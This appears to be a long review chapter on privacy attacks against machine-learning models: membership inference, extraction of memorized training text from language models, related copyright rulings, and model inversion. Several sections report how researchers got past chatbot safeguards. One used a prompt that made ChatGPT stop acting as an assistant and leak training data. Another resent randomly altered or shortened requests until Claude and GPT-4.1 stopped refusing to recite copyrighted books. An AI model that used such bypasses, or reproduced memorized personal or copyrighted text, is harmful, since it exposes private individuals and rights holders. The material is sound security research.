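On fair tests, the attacks that need little compute barely worked. They may have been too weak, or pretraining may leave too little to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running the stronger attack, which needs more compute. They pretrained over 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of web texts, so every text was a member for some models and a non-member for others. The largest training sets held 50 million texts, and the training data ran to over 20 billion tokens.

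They used 128 shadow models for each attack. Doubling this to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so a lack of shadow models doesn't explain the results. In the main experiment, they followed a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, with one pass over the data:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

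The attack did clearly better than guessing but never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected its success to stay about the same as models and datasets grew together, and could not fully explain the drops. When they kept the dataset at 8.3 million texts and changed only the model, larger models were consistently more vulnerable.

Repeating the training data had a larger effect. The attack's AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model that saw its whole dataset once. When the same model trained on half the data twice, the AUC rose to 0.744, although the total amount of training was the same. Against a 140-million-parameter model trained for ten passes over the full dataset, the AUC was 0.797.

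Even the attack's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, 713 were members, from a pool in which half the texts were members. The same attack had exceeded 99% precision on small photographs with a similar share of members in the pool. Many individual results also changed when the researchers altered only the order of the training data. Texts seen late in training were easier to detect, and longer texts often were too. The model would not readily output any of the 713 members word for word, so detecting a text and extracting it are separate risks.

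### Controlled tests on OLMo

These models were small, and Hayes and colleagues had built them for the experiment. Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the models' training data, code and copies saved during training.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the official mid-training of the version with 1 billion parameters, a stage of 50 billion tokens that follows 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all real text, matched on source, length and difficulty for the model. They added one document from each pair to the training data, chosen by coin flip, and kept everything else in the official order. The institute's own model therefore shows how training would have turned out without the inserted documents, a perfect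 reference that no real attacker would have.

The main results concern 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One document in each pair was inserted into the training data once. Training made the inserted document's tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to its partner. The effect favored the inserted document in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure clearly leaves a trace. But the trace varied so much between documents that it rarely identified an individual member. With the perfect reference model, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 79% of the documents it flagged would be members if half the candidates were, but only 17% would be if one in 20 candidates were.

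When the reference was a model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, the attack worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.745. Using the published model from just before mid-training as the reference gave 0.603. Without any reference model, the best AUC was 0.566, and the plain loss gave 0.519.

Some documents were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. It found 14% of papers inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though each estimate rests on only about 100 pairs. Later training weakened the effect without removing it. Documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of mid-training. Turning the finished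 model into a chat assistant preserved 89% of the average effect, but the AUC fell to 0.697.

The other study, *OLMo-Detect* (Tao Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), tested more attacks and larger models. It drew members and non-members from nine sources across all stages of training and matched them on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. It rejected any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-word runs with the training data. A word-counting classifier could not separate the resulting sets. The study then ran 18 attacks on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The old zlib method reached the best average AUC, 0.68, and no newer method beat it. Average success rose slightly with size, from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.61 for the largest.

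Problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets were an exception. The more effective attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86 on them and 0.59 on everything else, and repetition in the training data did not explain the gap. Text difficulty may explain part of it, since this benchmark did not match members and non-members for difficulty. The zlib method, for instance, scored only 0.517 on Banaei and colleagues' pairs, which were equally difficult.

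Shi, Xiang and colleagues also loosened the matching to see how a carelessly built test set would affect the results. AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, and some fell. On web pages about mathematics, the loss attack's AUC rose by 0.29 while the zlib method's fell by 0.31. A badly built test set can therefore make a working attack look ineffective or a useless one look effective.

In *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, a position paper from November 2026, Baidoo and Diboo make much the same case against accuracy and AUC as Carlini and colleagues made in their work on classifiers. They also call for common benchmarks that account for a model's design and training stage. The OLMo 2 experiment supports their main point, since an attack with an AUC of 0.767 detected 3.8% of members. There is much less evidence for their proposed replacement, a single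 score that combines five signals, which they illustrate with assumed weights instead of an experiment. Like AUC, that score could hide an attack's weakness at low false-positive rates. They also describe Hayes and colleagues' data as assembled after training, although it came from random splits made beforehand.

### Fine-tuned models and whole collections

Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a small dataset, so each text has more influence on the model. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, attacked a version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions with written-out reasoning. The attack reached an AUC of 0.793 for a single question and 0.993 for a set of 20. Such results make fine-tuned models a more practical target, and *SoK: Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to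 Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) focuses on protecting them. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, survey the wider field, including attacks on models that combine text with images.

The improvement from one question to 20 comes from averaging, which works for pretraining data too. Puerto and colleagues built on a method called dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2024. They cut each document into passages short enough for the model and calculated ten membership scores for each passage. A simple classifier, trained on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members, combined the ten scores into one. They then compared the average for the whole collection with the average for known non-members:

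collection score = (mean of the collection − mean of the non-members) / √(variance of the collection + variance of the non-members)

Membership inference against the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model gave an AUC for scientific papers of 0.501 for a sentence, 0.697 for a whole paper and 0.943 for a collection of 500 papers. Averaging over passages doesn't help if the individual passages contain no evidence of membership. For collections of 500 code files from GitHub the AUC was 0.497, and for court opinions 0.551. Further training made a large difference. After four passes over a small set of Wikipedia articles, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave an AUC of 0.997 for collections of 500, although single sentences remained undetectable.

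Banaei and colleagues' figures show why averaging helps. The difference between an inserted document and its partner averaged 0.0221 on their scale, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. For one pair, the random variation is larger than the effect. Across 13 pairs, the standard error of the average is

0.0309 / √13 ≈ 0.0086

so an average effect of 0.0221 lies about 2.6 standard errors above zero. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it about 80% of the time. With the weaker, published reference model, the same test needs 87 pairs.

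The calculation assumes that the non-members are comparable. Training a model on many scientific papers also makes scientific papers it never saw more predictable. In the OLMo 2 experiment, this effect on the held-out papers was nearly twice as large as the effect of membership. Banaei and colleagues took collections of 13 papers that they had never inserted and compared them with Stack Exchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Larger collections would not help, because averaging over more documents doesn't remove the difference between papers and posts.

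### What a positive result can prove

For a single document that appeared once in pretraining, a positive result is weak evidence. At the OLMo 2 experiment's true positive rate of 3.8% and false positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8. With even prior odds, more than a fifth of the flagged documents would still be non-members. Even those rates required a reference model that no author could obtain. The evidence is much stronger for a document that the model was trained on eight times, or for a small fine-tuning set. A negative result for a document that appeared only once proves little, since most such documents in the OLMo 2 experiment went undetected at strict thresholds.

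Even a correct positive does not reveal where the developer got the text. A famous passage from a novel may appear on hundreds of websites, so detecting it in the training data does not show that the developer used the book. Showing that the model trained on most of the book's passages would be better evidence, though the developer could still have found a copy on someone else's site.

A publisher can make a stronger case about a whole archive than about one article if it has suitable non-members. Puerto and colleagues suggest using material that the owner prepared but never released. This material would have to match the published texts in date, subject and style. Rejected articles, for example, might differ from accepted ones in ways that reintroduce the flaw in WikiMIA.

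Planting random sequences in advance avoids this difficulty, and Meeus and colleagues report that Zhang and others see it as a workable way to prove that a model trained on certain data. A publisher could generate 1,000 sequences, hide one at random in its web pages and keep the rest secret. If a model never trained on the pages, the hidden sequence has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring best. The method can't help with books already in circulation, and a model may not memorize the sequence well enough for it to be detected. In CroissantLLM, detection reached an AUC of only 0.70 even for sequences repeated 1,000 times, so a publisher would probably need to plant many sequences.

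## Extracting memorized text from language models

In training data extraction, an attacker gets a model to write out parts of its training data. Unlike membership inference, this doesn't require a text to test. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the attack on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. The attacker looks for passages that the model predicts almost perfectly, and a model can have a few of these even if it hardly overfits on average. Many researchers at the time assumed that large language models leaked little because they hardly overfit. GPT-2's average loss, for example, was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text.

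### The attack on GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2, in three batches of 200,000. They used an empty prompt for the first batch. For the second, they sampled the first 20 or so tokens more randomly, which made the text more varied. In the third, each sample continued five to ten tokens from a web page.

They then used membership inference to guess which samples contained training data. Ranking the samples by loss worked badly, because GPT-2 also gives a high probability to repetitive text, such as "I love you" repeated many times. Rankings that corrected for a text's difficulty worked better. Two used smaller versions of GPT-2 as reference models, which had trained on the same text but had less capacity to memorize it. Others used the text's size after zlib compression or GPT-2's predictions for the same text in lower case.

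The researchers ranked three batches of samples in six ways, which gave 18 lists. They picked 100 samples from the top 1,000 of each list, searched the web for all 1,800, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. They found 604 distinct memorized samples, about a third of the candidates. The zlib ranking of the samples that continued web text worked best, with 67 of 100 memorized. Ranking the first batch by loss alone found 9 of 100. The zlib comparison does little better than guessing on a typical document, but here it was used only to pick out extreme cases.

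Most of the 604 memorized samples were news, log files, licenses and similar public text, but 46 named individuals in text other than news, and 32 included contact details, half of them for private individuals. One sample gave a person's full name, home address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in only one training document. All the text came from public web pages, but some of it had since been removed from them. The count of 604 is a lower limit because the researchers checked only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples.

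### What counts as memorized

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. Researchers define memorization in several ways, which can give very different counts for the same model.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) calls a text "extractable" if an attacker who doesn't have the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it word for word. It calls a text "discoverable" if the model produces it when given the words that come before it in the training data. The usual test for discoverable text gives the model 50 tokens from the training data and checks whether it writes the next 50 exactly when it always chooses the most probable token.

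Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A probabilistic definition therefore asks how likely the model is to produce the passage:

probability of the passage = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

where each *p* is the probability of the correct next token, given everything before it. Researchers can calculate this directly from an open model without generating any text.

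Suppose the hospital's language model is given the first 50 tokens of a patient's letter. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the next 50 tokens except one, which gets 0.4 while a wrong alternative gets 0.5. A model that always takes the most probable token will choose the wrong one there, so the letter isn't discoverable by the usual test. If the model samples its tokens, the probability of the exact text is 0.9⁴⁹ × 0.4, or 0.23%, which is about one success in 440 attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts any text with a probability above 0.1% as memorized, so it would count this letter. The letter might still not be extractable in Nasr and colleagues' sense, because an attacker without the first 50 tokens may never find a prompt that works.

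The choice of test matters just as much with real text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculated a 35.2% probability that the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 would produce one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so an attacker would need about three attempts on average. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested sequences from the whole novel on the largest Llama 2 model. Of these, 7.2% counted as extracted under the usual test and 20.9% under the probabilistic one.

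Nasr and colleagues compared the first two definitions on 16,647 sequences from the training data of GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters:

| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extractable | 3,211 | 11,019 |

Random prompts recovered more than a third of the discoverable sequences, but this required several hundred billion tokens of output. They also recovered 618 sequences that the standard test had missed.

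A match can also be a false positive, because a good model can sometimes guess a short passage it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this by giving the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the first group and 1.8% of the second, which it could not have memorized, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions in the first group were false positives. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

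They argue that a claim of memorization always needs such a comparison. For a novel, they compared the probabilities of its passages with those in a newer book by the same author, published after training. If a passage was more probable than anything in the newer book, they counted it as memorized. On this basis, Llama 3.1, in its 70-billion-parameter version, had memorized most of *The Da Vinci Code*, but much less of the book was practical to extract:

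| What counts | Share of *The Da Vinci Code* |
|---|---|
| Exact text, 95% likely to appear within 100,000 attempts | 12.3% |
| The same, allowing changes to up to five tokens | 18.7% |
| Exact text, more probable than anything in the newer book | 68.5% |

Extracting a passage could take 3 × 10²¹ attempts at the lowest probability that counted as memorized for this book. That would take almost seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and that someone could realistically obtain.

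### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Larger models memorize more. GPT-2's training data included a document that listed web links, some of them many times. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times. A version with 345 million parameters reproduced about half of these, and the smallest reproduced none. Nasr and colleagues saw the same pattern when they generated a billion tokens from each of several newer models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA produced about 630,000 distinct 50-token sequences that also appeared in public web datasets, and the 65-billion-parameter version produced 2.9 million. Falcon, with 40 billion parameters, produced only 200,000, so size isn't the only influence. Some of that difference may come from how closely the public datasets match each model's training data.

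Repetition has a large effect, as *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found with two recent open models. It gave each model the beginnings of 1,000 sequences from its training data and measured how often the model wrote the next 50 tokens exactly:

| Times the sequence occurs in the training data | Comma | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2–9 times | 1.1% | 0.9% |
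| 10 times or more | 48.5% | 2.8% |

Only 26 of Comma's sequences occurred at least 10 times, so the 48.5% is a rough estimate. Yet those 26 accounted for more than half of its successful completions. The difference between the two models also shows that repetition alone can't predict how much a model will reproduce.

A longer prompt usually recovers more text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested prompts of 25 to 800 tokens and found that longer ones could extract more passages from books in the training data, with diminishing gains. Many passages could not be extracted at any length tested. In a novel published after training, longer prompts made only the copyright notice and popular quotations extractable, so they were not simply making all text easier to guess.

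The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its length. When Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first digits of pi, it continued correctly for 25 digits, but with "pi is" in front, it got 799 right. Failing to extract something is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized it.

### From open models to ChatGPT

The GPT-2 attack found only a few hundred examples partly because people had to check every candidate by hand. Nasr and colleagues automated the check for models with public training data. They built an index that could quickly find any 50-token sequence in that data, then searched it for everything the models wrote. They found that the old attack had been recovering far more memorized text than anyone had been able to verify.

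OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers searched for matches in 9 terabytes of text from public datasets instead. They set the minimum match length at 50 tokens after testing news articles written later than those datasets. Apart from quotations, no article shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with the older text.

ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time, at first seemed safer than any other model the researchers had tested. Only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a match. They then found a kind of prompt that made it stop answering as an assistant and produce text as an ordinary language model would, which raised the rate 150-fold. For $200 in query fees, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct training examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorized personal information.

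The researchers estimated that they could recover about a gigabyte of text with a larger budget, but this assumes that ChatGPT would behave like the much smaller GPT-Neo. Searching their own collection also missed some matches. It identified memorized text in 70 of 494 outputs, while looking up the same outputs on the web by hand identified 150.

ChatGPT's training as an assistant had hidden the memorized text without removing it. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest examples they had extracted, it completed only 3.5% exactly. A related OpenAI model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. A developer who ran only the standard test on ChatGPT would have concluded that it had memorized very little. The researchers told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on the other commercial models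 they tried.

### Extracting whole books

Most of these studies measured averages over a whole dataset, which say little about any one work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues instead tested 200 books from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books, on 14 open models. They moved through each book 10 characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability of the next 50. They then measured what share of the book lay in passages above a given probability. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

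| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

On average, Llama 3.1 had memorized only about 0.6% of sequences from Books3, and less than 2% of most of the books tested was extractable at the researchers' usual threshold of 0.1%. But it had memorized *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984* almost completely. The researchers got it to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter* from only the first few words. They suspected that popular books would be easier to extract because other websites and documents repeat passages from them.

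These were open models that continue a text, and the researchers could control how the models chose tokens. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book, asked it to continue the passage exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. For *Harry Potter*, this took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

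The researchers counted only passages with at least 100 matching words, allowing small gaps. Their best-known results are for *Harry Potter*:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

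Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. *Harry Potter* was also an unusually easy target. Although the researchers had chosen most of the 13 books because Llama 3.1 had memorized them, most attempts on the 11 copyrighted ones recovered no more than 10% of the text. But Claude reproduced over 94% of four books, two of them in copyright, and even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced came to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and could not get any model past the opening.

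All four models are more than a year old, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The results show that commercial safeguards failed in 2025, but not how much text current models would reveal.

### Deduplication and filters

Developers can't just prevent all memorization, because models need some of it to be useful. In *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) distinguish six things a model can memorize: verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, writing styles, statistical properties of the training data, and the goals developers train it to follow. They consider the benefits and harms of each for the model's performance, privacy, security, copyright and auditing. A medical model has to memorize the standard dose of a drug but shouldn't memorize a named patient's diagnosis, although both are facts. Extraction tests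 usually look only for verbatim text, so they would miss a model that revealed the diagnosis in different words.

Repeated text is easier to extract, so one defense is to remove duplicates before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that this made models produce memorized text about ten times less often. They removed repeated passages as well as near-copies of whole documents. Coarser deduplication helps much less. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia trained with and without deduplication and extracted about 1.3 million distinct sequences from each of the 6.9-billion-parameter versions. GPT-2's developers had also removed duplicate documents, but the model still memorized an 87-character string that occurred 10 times, all in one document.

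Deduplication can't protect text that a model memorizes from a single copy. Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record, but Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues point out that the same person's details may appear on several web pages, so protecting each page separately may not be enough.

Other defenses act after training. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, or add a filter that blocks such text before it reaches the user. Ahmed and colleagues encountered both. Google's service sometimes returned an empty response with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but changing the settings and the wording of the request made this less frequent. Claude stopped refusing when they asked for shorter pieces. GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing a book after the first chapter, but sometimes accepted an identical request later.

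These safeguards make extraction slower and more expensive, but the text remains in the model's parameters. A filter that looks for exact matches lets through slightly altered copies. Filters can also create new leaks, which a later section covers. When a developer publishes the parameters, users can run the model without a filter.

### Memorization in court

Copyright law judges copying work by work, and a model might contain a copy of a work even if nobody ever gets the model to produce it. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and the memorized lyrics in the model could be infringing copies. Ahmed and colleagues note that the case was under appeal in January 2026.

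The Munich Regional Court reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, when GEMA won most of its case against the US AI music company Suno over six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court held that the model copies the songs because users can get the originals out of it. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in compressed form with some loss of detail. It found that training the model, its memorization of the songs, offering it to users and its outputs each infringed copyright. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages. The ruling conflicts with an earlier British ruling in the case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI, which makes image generators.

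Two US courts held in 2025 that training on copyrighted books can, within limits, be fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying. The authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues later tested *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who had sued Meta in one of the cases. They found that less than 0.4% of it was extractable from any model they tested at the thresholds they reported.

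Companies can't accurately describe their models as holding only general statistical patterns when one of those models can write out most of *Harry Potter*. But authors who sue as a group may struggle to show that they have all suffered the same copying, because models memorize some books almost completely and others hardly at all. If a developer loses, a US court can order the destruction of infringing material, which could include the model.

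The definition of memorization may also affect how a court rules. If the court treats the model itself as a copy, the most relevant figure for *The Da Vinci Code* could be the 68.5% that Llama 3.1 had memorized. If it considers only what users could realistically obtain, the 12.3% or 18.7% figure would be more relevant.

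## Model inversion

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer either one missing detail about a known person (also called attribute inference) or a whole input, such as a picture of someone's face. Unlike a language model, which can write out its training text, the model under attack may return only a classifier's scores or a recommended dose of a drug.

### Guessing a gene from a drug dose

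*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the attack with a model that suggests doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little risks a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The dose depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so medical researchers had fitted a linear formula that predicts it from a patient's genes, demographics and medical history. Journals often publish such formulas even when the patients' records stay private.

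The attacker knows a patient's dose and some demographic details, and wants to know which variant of a gene the patient has. VKORC1 has three: G/G, A/G and A/A. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker completes the patient's record with one of the variants and runs it through the model to get a predicted dose.
2. The attacker calculates how well that prediction fits the patient's real dose, given the usual size of the model's errors.
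3. The attacker multiplies the fit by how common the variant is, a figure that studies usually publish.
4. After doing this for every variant, the attacker picks the one with the highest result.

If other details are missing too, the attacker tries every combination and adds up the results for each variant.

Suppose a patient takes 24 mg a week and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. The fit is then exp(−(real dose − predicted dose)² / 200). With invented figures for the rest:

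| Variant | Predicted dose | Fit | Share of patients | Fit × share | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 44 mg | 0.135 | 36% | 0.049 | 9% |
| A/G | 34 mg | 0.607 | 34% | 0.206 | 37% |
| A/A | 24 mg | 1.000 | 30% | 0.300 | 54% |

Without the model, the attacker's best guess would be G/G. The low dose makes A/A the best guess, although A/A is the rarest variant in this example.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack on a model trained on 2,644 patients. The attack identified a patient's VKORC1 variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. It was about 5 percentage points less accurate than a model built specifically to predict the variant. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common variant was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model was more accurate.

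### Rebuilding a face from confidence scores

Trying every possible value is hopeless for a photograph with 10,304 pixels. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, instead let a face recognition model's confidence scores guide the search. The attacker knows only the name of a person the model can recognize. Starting from a blank image, the attacker tries to reduce

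cost = 1 − confidence that the image shows this person

At each step, the attacker works out how changing each pixel would affect the cost, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower it. This is much like training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the input changes.

The researchers trained three models on black-and-white photographs of 40 people, with seven pictures of each. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to match each reconstructed face to one of five photographs or say that the person was not among them. For the simplest model, a single-layer network, the workers were right 75% of the time overall and up to 87% of the time when the person was among the photographs. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. The two networks with hidden layers produced blurrier faces, which the workers recognized less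 often.

An attacker who can see the parameters can calculate each step directly. An attacker with only black-box access has to estimate each step by changing one pixel at a time, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. The black-box attack took about a minute against the simplest model, but would have taken 50 to 80 days against the others. When the researchers rounded the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, the black-box attack no longer produced a recognizable face. They did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

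### Does inversion reveal anything about the training data?

Shokri and colleagues objected that the warfarin attack need not involve any leak from the training data. The link between VKORC1 and the right dose is a scientific fact that holds for all patients, so an attacker could make the same guess with a formula fitted to different people. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, made this argument in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. Other experts made the general case in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), part of a dispute over US census data.

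Shokri and colleagues also doubted that inverted images show training data. They argued that the attack produces something like an average of a class, which looks like a particular person in face recognition only because every picture in the class shows that person. When they inverted a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes include birds and trucks, the resulting images matched no training image and were mostly unrecognizable.

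One way to test the objection is to compare the attack's accuracy on people inside and outside the training data. For VKORC1, Fredrikson and colleagues' attack was 3 percentage points more accurate on the 2,644 training patients than on 853 others. The gap was similar on average when they repeated the experiment with different splits of the data, so the model did leak something about the patients it was trained on. But the attack beat guessing by up to 22 points, so patients outside the training data were almost as exposed, and the objection is mostly right in this case.

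The objection that model inversion only reveals facts about a population is much weaker for another experiment in the 2015 paper. BigML, a machine learning service, hosted decision trees, which classify a record by applying a series of tests to it. Anyone who downloaded a tree could also see how many training records had followed each path through it. One tree was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, which had also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. Using the counts, the attack identified 21% of the people who had admitted cheating, without wrongly identifying anyone else. The paper also reports a test on trees trained on random halves of the data, in which being in the training half raised the attack's precision by as much as 70%. Chance alone decided who was in which half, so a fact about the whole population can't explain that difference.

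The attack was less useful on a larger survey with 16,127 usable responses. It again produced no false positives when inferring who had watched a pornographic film in the past year, but it identified only 0.7% of the people who had.

Another reply is that a patient whose genes become known is harmed whether or not the model trained on that patient's record. This is a reason to consider who should have access to a model, but differential privacy doesn't address it, because it limits only what one person's participation can reveal. Fredrikson and colleagues tested differential privacy on the warfarin model. With ε at 1 or below, the attack did no better on training patients than on others, and its accuracy on VKORC1 was at most about 5 points above guessing. The added noise had apparently also hidden much of the medical relationship. In simulated clinical trials, private models with ε of 5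 or below raised the risk of death and other serious outcomes to as much as 1.26 times that of standard care, in which everyone starts on the same dose. The researchers concluded that restricting access to the model may be the best answer when privacy and usefulness conflict this directly.

### Searching among realistic faces

The 2015 method works poorly on deep networks, because a search through all possible pixel values can end on an image that looks like nobody but still gets a high confidence score. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2020) limits the search to realistic faces. The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on public photographs of other people. Part of this network, the generator *G*, learns to turn a list of numbers *w* into a convincing face. The attacker then looks for the *w* that minimizes

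cost = −log(confidence that *G*(*w*) shows the target) + λ × (penalty for an unrealistic image)

where λ sets how much realism counts. Against a leading face recognition model, this improved identification by about 75% over earlier attacks. Zhang and colleagues also proved that more predictive models are more vulnerable, because the attack exploits the same link between features and labels that makes a model accurate.

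Later attacks mostly improved the generator or reduced the computation required. In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), Chen, Kahla and colleagues trained a generator specifically for inversion, using the target model's predictions on public images. The Plug-and-Play Attack of 2022 uses StyleGAN, an existing type of generator that produces sharp, detailed faces. The attack became the usual test for new defenses.

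### Judging whether the face is the right one

A good generator makes every reconstruction look like a real person, so realism is no longer evidence that the attack succeeded. Researchers usually use a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target model, to check whether a reconstruction shows the right person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that such classifiers accept many faces that look nothing like the person they are supposed to show.

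They asked Gemini 2.0, a Google model that can interpret images, to compare each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target. In a check with real photographs, it recognized 94% of matching people and rejected 96% of mismatches. Across 27 combinations of attack, model and data, some attacks had scored above 90% with the usual judge, but none reached 80% with Gemini:

| Attack and target model | Photographs used for the generator | Success, usual judge | Success, Gemini |
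|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-Play on ResNet-152 | A different collection | 86.8% | 30.3% |
| LOMMA on IR152 | The same collection as the target's | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| LOMMA on IR152 | A different collection | 77.7% | 44.9% |

In the first row, Gemini classified as failures about two-thirds of the images that the usual judge accepted. Ho and colleagues attribute this to adversarial examples. The attack optimizes an image until one classifier accepts it, and if that classifier is wrong, a second one trained on the same data tends to be wrong too. In one test, the usual judge accepted 89% of failed reconstructions as the target, but only 0.9% of ordinary photographs of other people. The last two rows show how much an attack can depend on having public photographs similar to the private ones.

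Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that tests can also underestimate attacks, because researchers often use an attack's published settings even when the defense disrupts the calculations the attack relies on. They changed the attack's loss and made its steps ten times larger. Measured with the usual judge, success against NegLS, a recent defense, rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Against another defense, Trap-MID, it rose from 40.1% to 87.3%, higher than the 82.3% the standard attack achieved against an undefended model.

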